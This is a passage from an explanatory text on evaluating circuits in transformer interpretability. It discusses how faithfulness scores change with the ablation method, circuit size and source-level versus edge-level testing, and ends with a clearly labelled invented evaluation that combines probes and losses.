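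Their claim is narrow because they did not work out what happens at the output positions, where the three inputs meet. The network could still calculate a quotient there. The sufficiency test also blocked only attention and left every MLP running, so it shows how information reaches the output positions but not how the network turns it into a digit.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Scores based on the model's output also have weaknesses. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, the one that identifies which of two people receives something. The paper that introduced it had reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. That test mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit and specified the token positions at which each head in the circuit was active.

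Miller and colleagues varied these choices by ablating individual connections instead of whole heads, using values from other prompts instead of means, and ignoring token positions. The same circuit scored above 100% under some combinations and below 0% under others. A score above 100% is possible because ablation can remove components that work against the right answer. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which ablated individual connections at specific token positions, had a median score well above 100%.

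Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The original researchers divided the averages, and averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores on the same circuit.

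An average can also hide large errors that cancel out. A circuit that scores 0% on half of the prompts and 200% on the other half averages 100%, but doesn't reproduce the model on any of them. The GPT-2 circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

Some of this disagreement has no right answer, because the ablation partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer whose weights a program had written, so they knew exactly how it worked. One connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if the test is to zero its value, which breaks the model, but not if the test is to replace its value with one from another input, which changes nothing. Automatic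 search methods recovered the true circuit perfectly once the researchers defined it with the same kind of ablation that the search used.

Gao and colleagues faced the same problem on a task in which the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so swapping activations between them would leave the name in place, and the part of the circuit that copies it would look unnecessary. Mean ablation over the training data removes the name, which is one reason they preferred it.

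### Scoring circuits across many sizes

The score also depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows. The whole model has a faithfulness of 1, so a researcher can always improve a method's score by including more of the model. The MIB benchmark therefore tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plots faithfulness against size.

Mueller and colleagues compute two numbers from this curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, so higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so lower is better. If faithfulness were 0.5 for half the range of sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect match at every size. CMD would be 0.5, because it also counts doing better than the model as an error. CPR suits a researcher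 looking for components that help performance, while CMD suits one who wants to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

The benchmark includes random circuits as a baseline for the other scores. On the two-names task in GPT-2, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, while circuits found by a fast method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients had a CMD of 0.03. On hard school science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, random circuits scored 0.74 and the same method scored 0.18. A version of the method that selected whole components instead of individual connections scored 0.69, only slightly better than the random circuits.

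A method with a good faithfulness score can still fail to find the right connections. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked that circuit's connections above the others. The method that measures the exact effect of ablating each connection had the best CMD in GPT-2, 0.02, but its AUC on the known circuit was only 0.28, lower than the 0.44 for random rankings. This may be partly because the method is slow, so they had to use fewer examples. Ablating connections one at a time also misses how they work together.

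Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that both summaries also give little weight to small circuits. Performance between 1% and 2% of the model counts for no more than performance between 50% and 51%, where almost any ranking has recovered the behaviour. The curve measures only sufficiency, so a circuit can score well even if the intact model has another way to do the task.

### Connections that the circuit doesn't contain

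A circuit can also score well on a test because of connections outside it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a sequence repeats five earlier tokens and the model must produce the token that followed them. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the tokens were and ran each search three times, with new data each time, which gave 75 circuits.

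Each circuit was a list of connections between components. In an edge-level test, the researchers kept only those connections and ablated the rest. In a source-level test, they kept every outgoing connection from any component with at least one connection in the circuit. If a head sends its output to 200 later components and the search selected one of those connections, the source-level test keeps all 200.

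Source-level testing raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, so a circuit that fails almost completely on its own can look nearly perfect. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies test whole components this way.

The circuits did well on the stricter test too. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing the circuit left accuracy at 0% in 69 of the 75 cases, and in the other six the model got at most one answer in 225 right. Each circuit also beat 100 random ones with the same number of connections. That control is fairly weak, because randomly chosen connections may not form a path from the input to the output.

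Yet the circuits differed a great deal. In the largest model, two searches with equally common tokens shared on average only 38% of the connections that either had found. Circuits for rare and common tokens differed slightly more, which could suggest that the model handles them differently. To check, the researchers added the connections found in only one condition to the core shared by all conditions. These connections helped 81% to 97% as much in the other conditions as in their own. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

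Most of the differences between the circuits therefore came from the search. A circuit that passes necessity and sufficiency tests can be one of many that would pass, so high scores are weaker evidence for its exact list of connections than they appear. A practical remedy is to repeat the search and keep only the connections found in most runs. These results come mainly from one artificial task, though a smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave a similar result. The same methods did detect a difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

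### An invented evaluation

The following invented evaluation shows how output measurements and probes can be used together. The target variable is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and an unrelated probe detects whether a quotation is still open. Both variables split the inputs evenly, so chance accuracy is 50%. Task loss is the loss on sentences that continue with "is" or "are", and validation loss is the loss on ordinary text.

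The experimenter mean-ablates one whole attention layer and two candidate circuits of four heads each, heads A and heads B. As a control, they also ablate four random heads from the same layers as heads B. The probes read the activations at the word before the verb, at a layer after all of these components. The unrelated probe is frozen.

| Ablated | Frozen target probe | Refitted target probe | Unrelated probe | Validation loss | Task loss |
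|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 98% | 95% | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Whole layer | 62% | 91% | 60% | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| Heads A | 70% | 97% | 94% | 1.21 | 0.41 |
| Heads B | 71% | 74% | 94% | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Matched random heads | 96% | 97% | 94% | 1.24 | 0.43 |

A researcher who looked only at the frozen probe would choose the whole layer, which lowers the probe's accuracy by 36 points. Heads A would come second with a drop of 28 points, and heads B last with 27.

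The other columns show that the whole layer is not a specific circuit. A refitted probe recovers to 91%, so most of the frozen probe's drop came from a change in how the activations encode number. The unrelated probe loses 35 points, almost as many as the target probe. Validation loss rises by 1.90 nats, taking perplexity from about 3.3 to 22, so the model has become much worse at predicting text of every kind. Task loss rises more than for any other ablation, as we would expect from a model this badly damaged, so ranking the candidates by task loss alone would also pick the wrong one.

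Removing heads A does no general damage, but the refitted probe still decodes number with 97% accuracy, and task loss rises by only 0.01 nats. The ablation moved the information away from the direction that the frozen probe uses, and the model still chooses the right verb. Heads A might normally help with number while other heads compensate for their removal. Holding later heads at their normal values would test this explanation, but nothing in the table supports it.

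Heads B are the only candidate that the full table supports. Refitting the probe recovers only three of the 27 lost points, so most of the linearly readable information about number is gone. The unrelated probe loses one point, as it does when the experimenter removes random heads. Validation loss rises by 0.06 nats, close to the 0.04 for the random heads, so general damage of that size can't explain the result. Task loss rises by 1.10 nats for heads B and by 0.03 for the random heads, which shows that the model's choice of verb depends on heads B.

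A real study would use many random sets, and would repeat the measurements on new inputs if heads B came from a search.

If the ablation removed only the subject's number and the model split its probability evenly between the two verb forms, task loss would rise by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The actual rise of 1.10 nats means that the ablation also pushed the model towards wrong answers on some sentences, or damaged something else that these sentences need. Optimal ablation and the loss on matching past-tense sentences would help to distinguish these two explanations.

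The table also contains no sufficiency test, because in every row the experimenter removed something and left the rest of the model running. Four heads are unlikely to pass such a test alone, since the model needs other components to work out that a verb comes next. The experimenter would have to keep only the selected connections, add components until faithfulness came close to 1, and report the circuit's size. If the circuit included most of the model, heads B would be a necessary part of a mechanism that the experimenter had not yet isolated.

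These measurements also don't show whether heads B compute the subject's number or only carry it to the verb. The experimenter could run the model on "The key near the cabinets" but replace the outputs of heads B with those from "The keys near the cabinets". If heads B carry the subject's number, the model should switch from "is" to "are". Using their outputs from "The key near the cabinet" instead should make no difference, because only the other noun has changed. To test whether heads B also compute the number, the experimenter could probe the activation at the subject before these heads act. If the number is already readable there, and changing it there changes the verb but not when the outputs of heads B are held fixed, then heads B are probably only carrying it.
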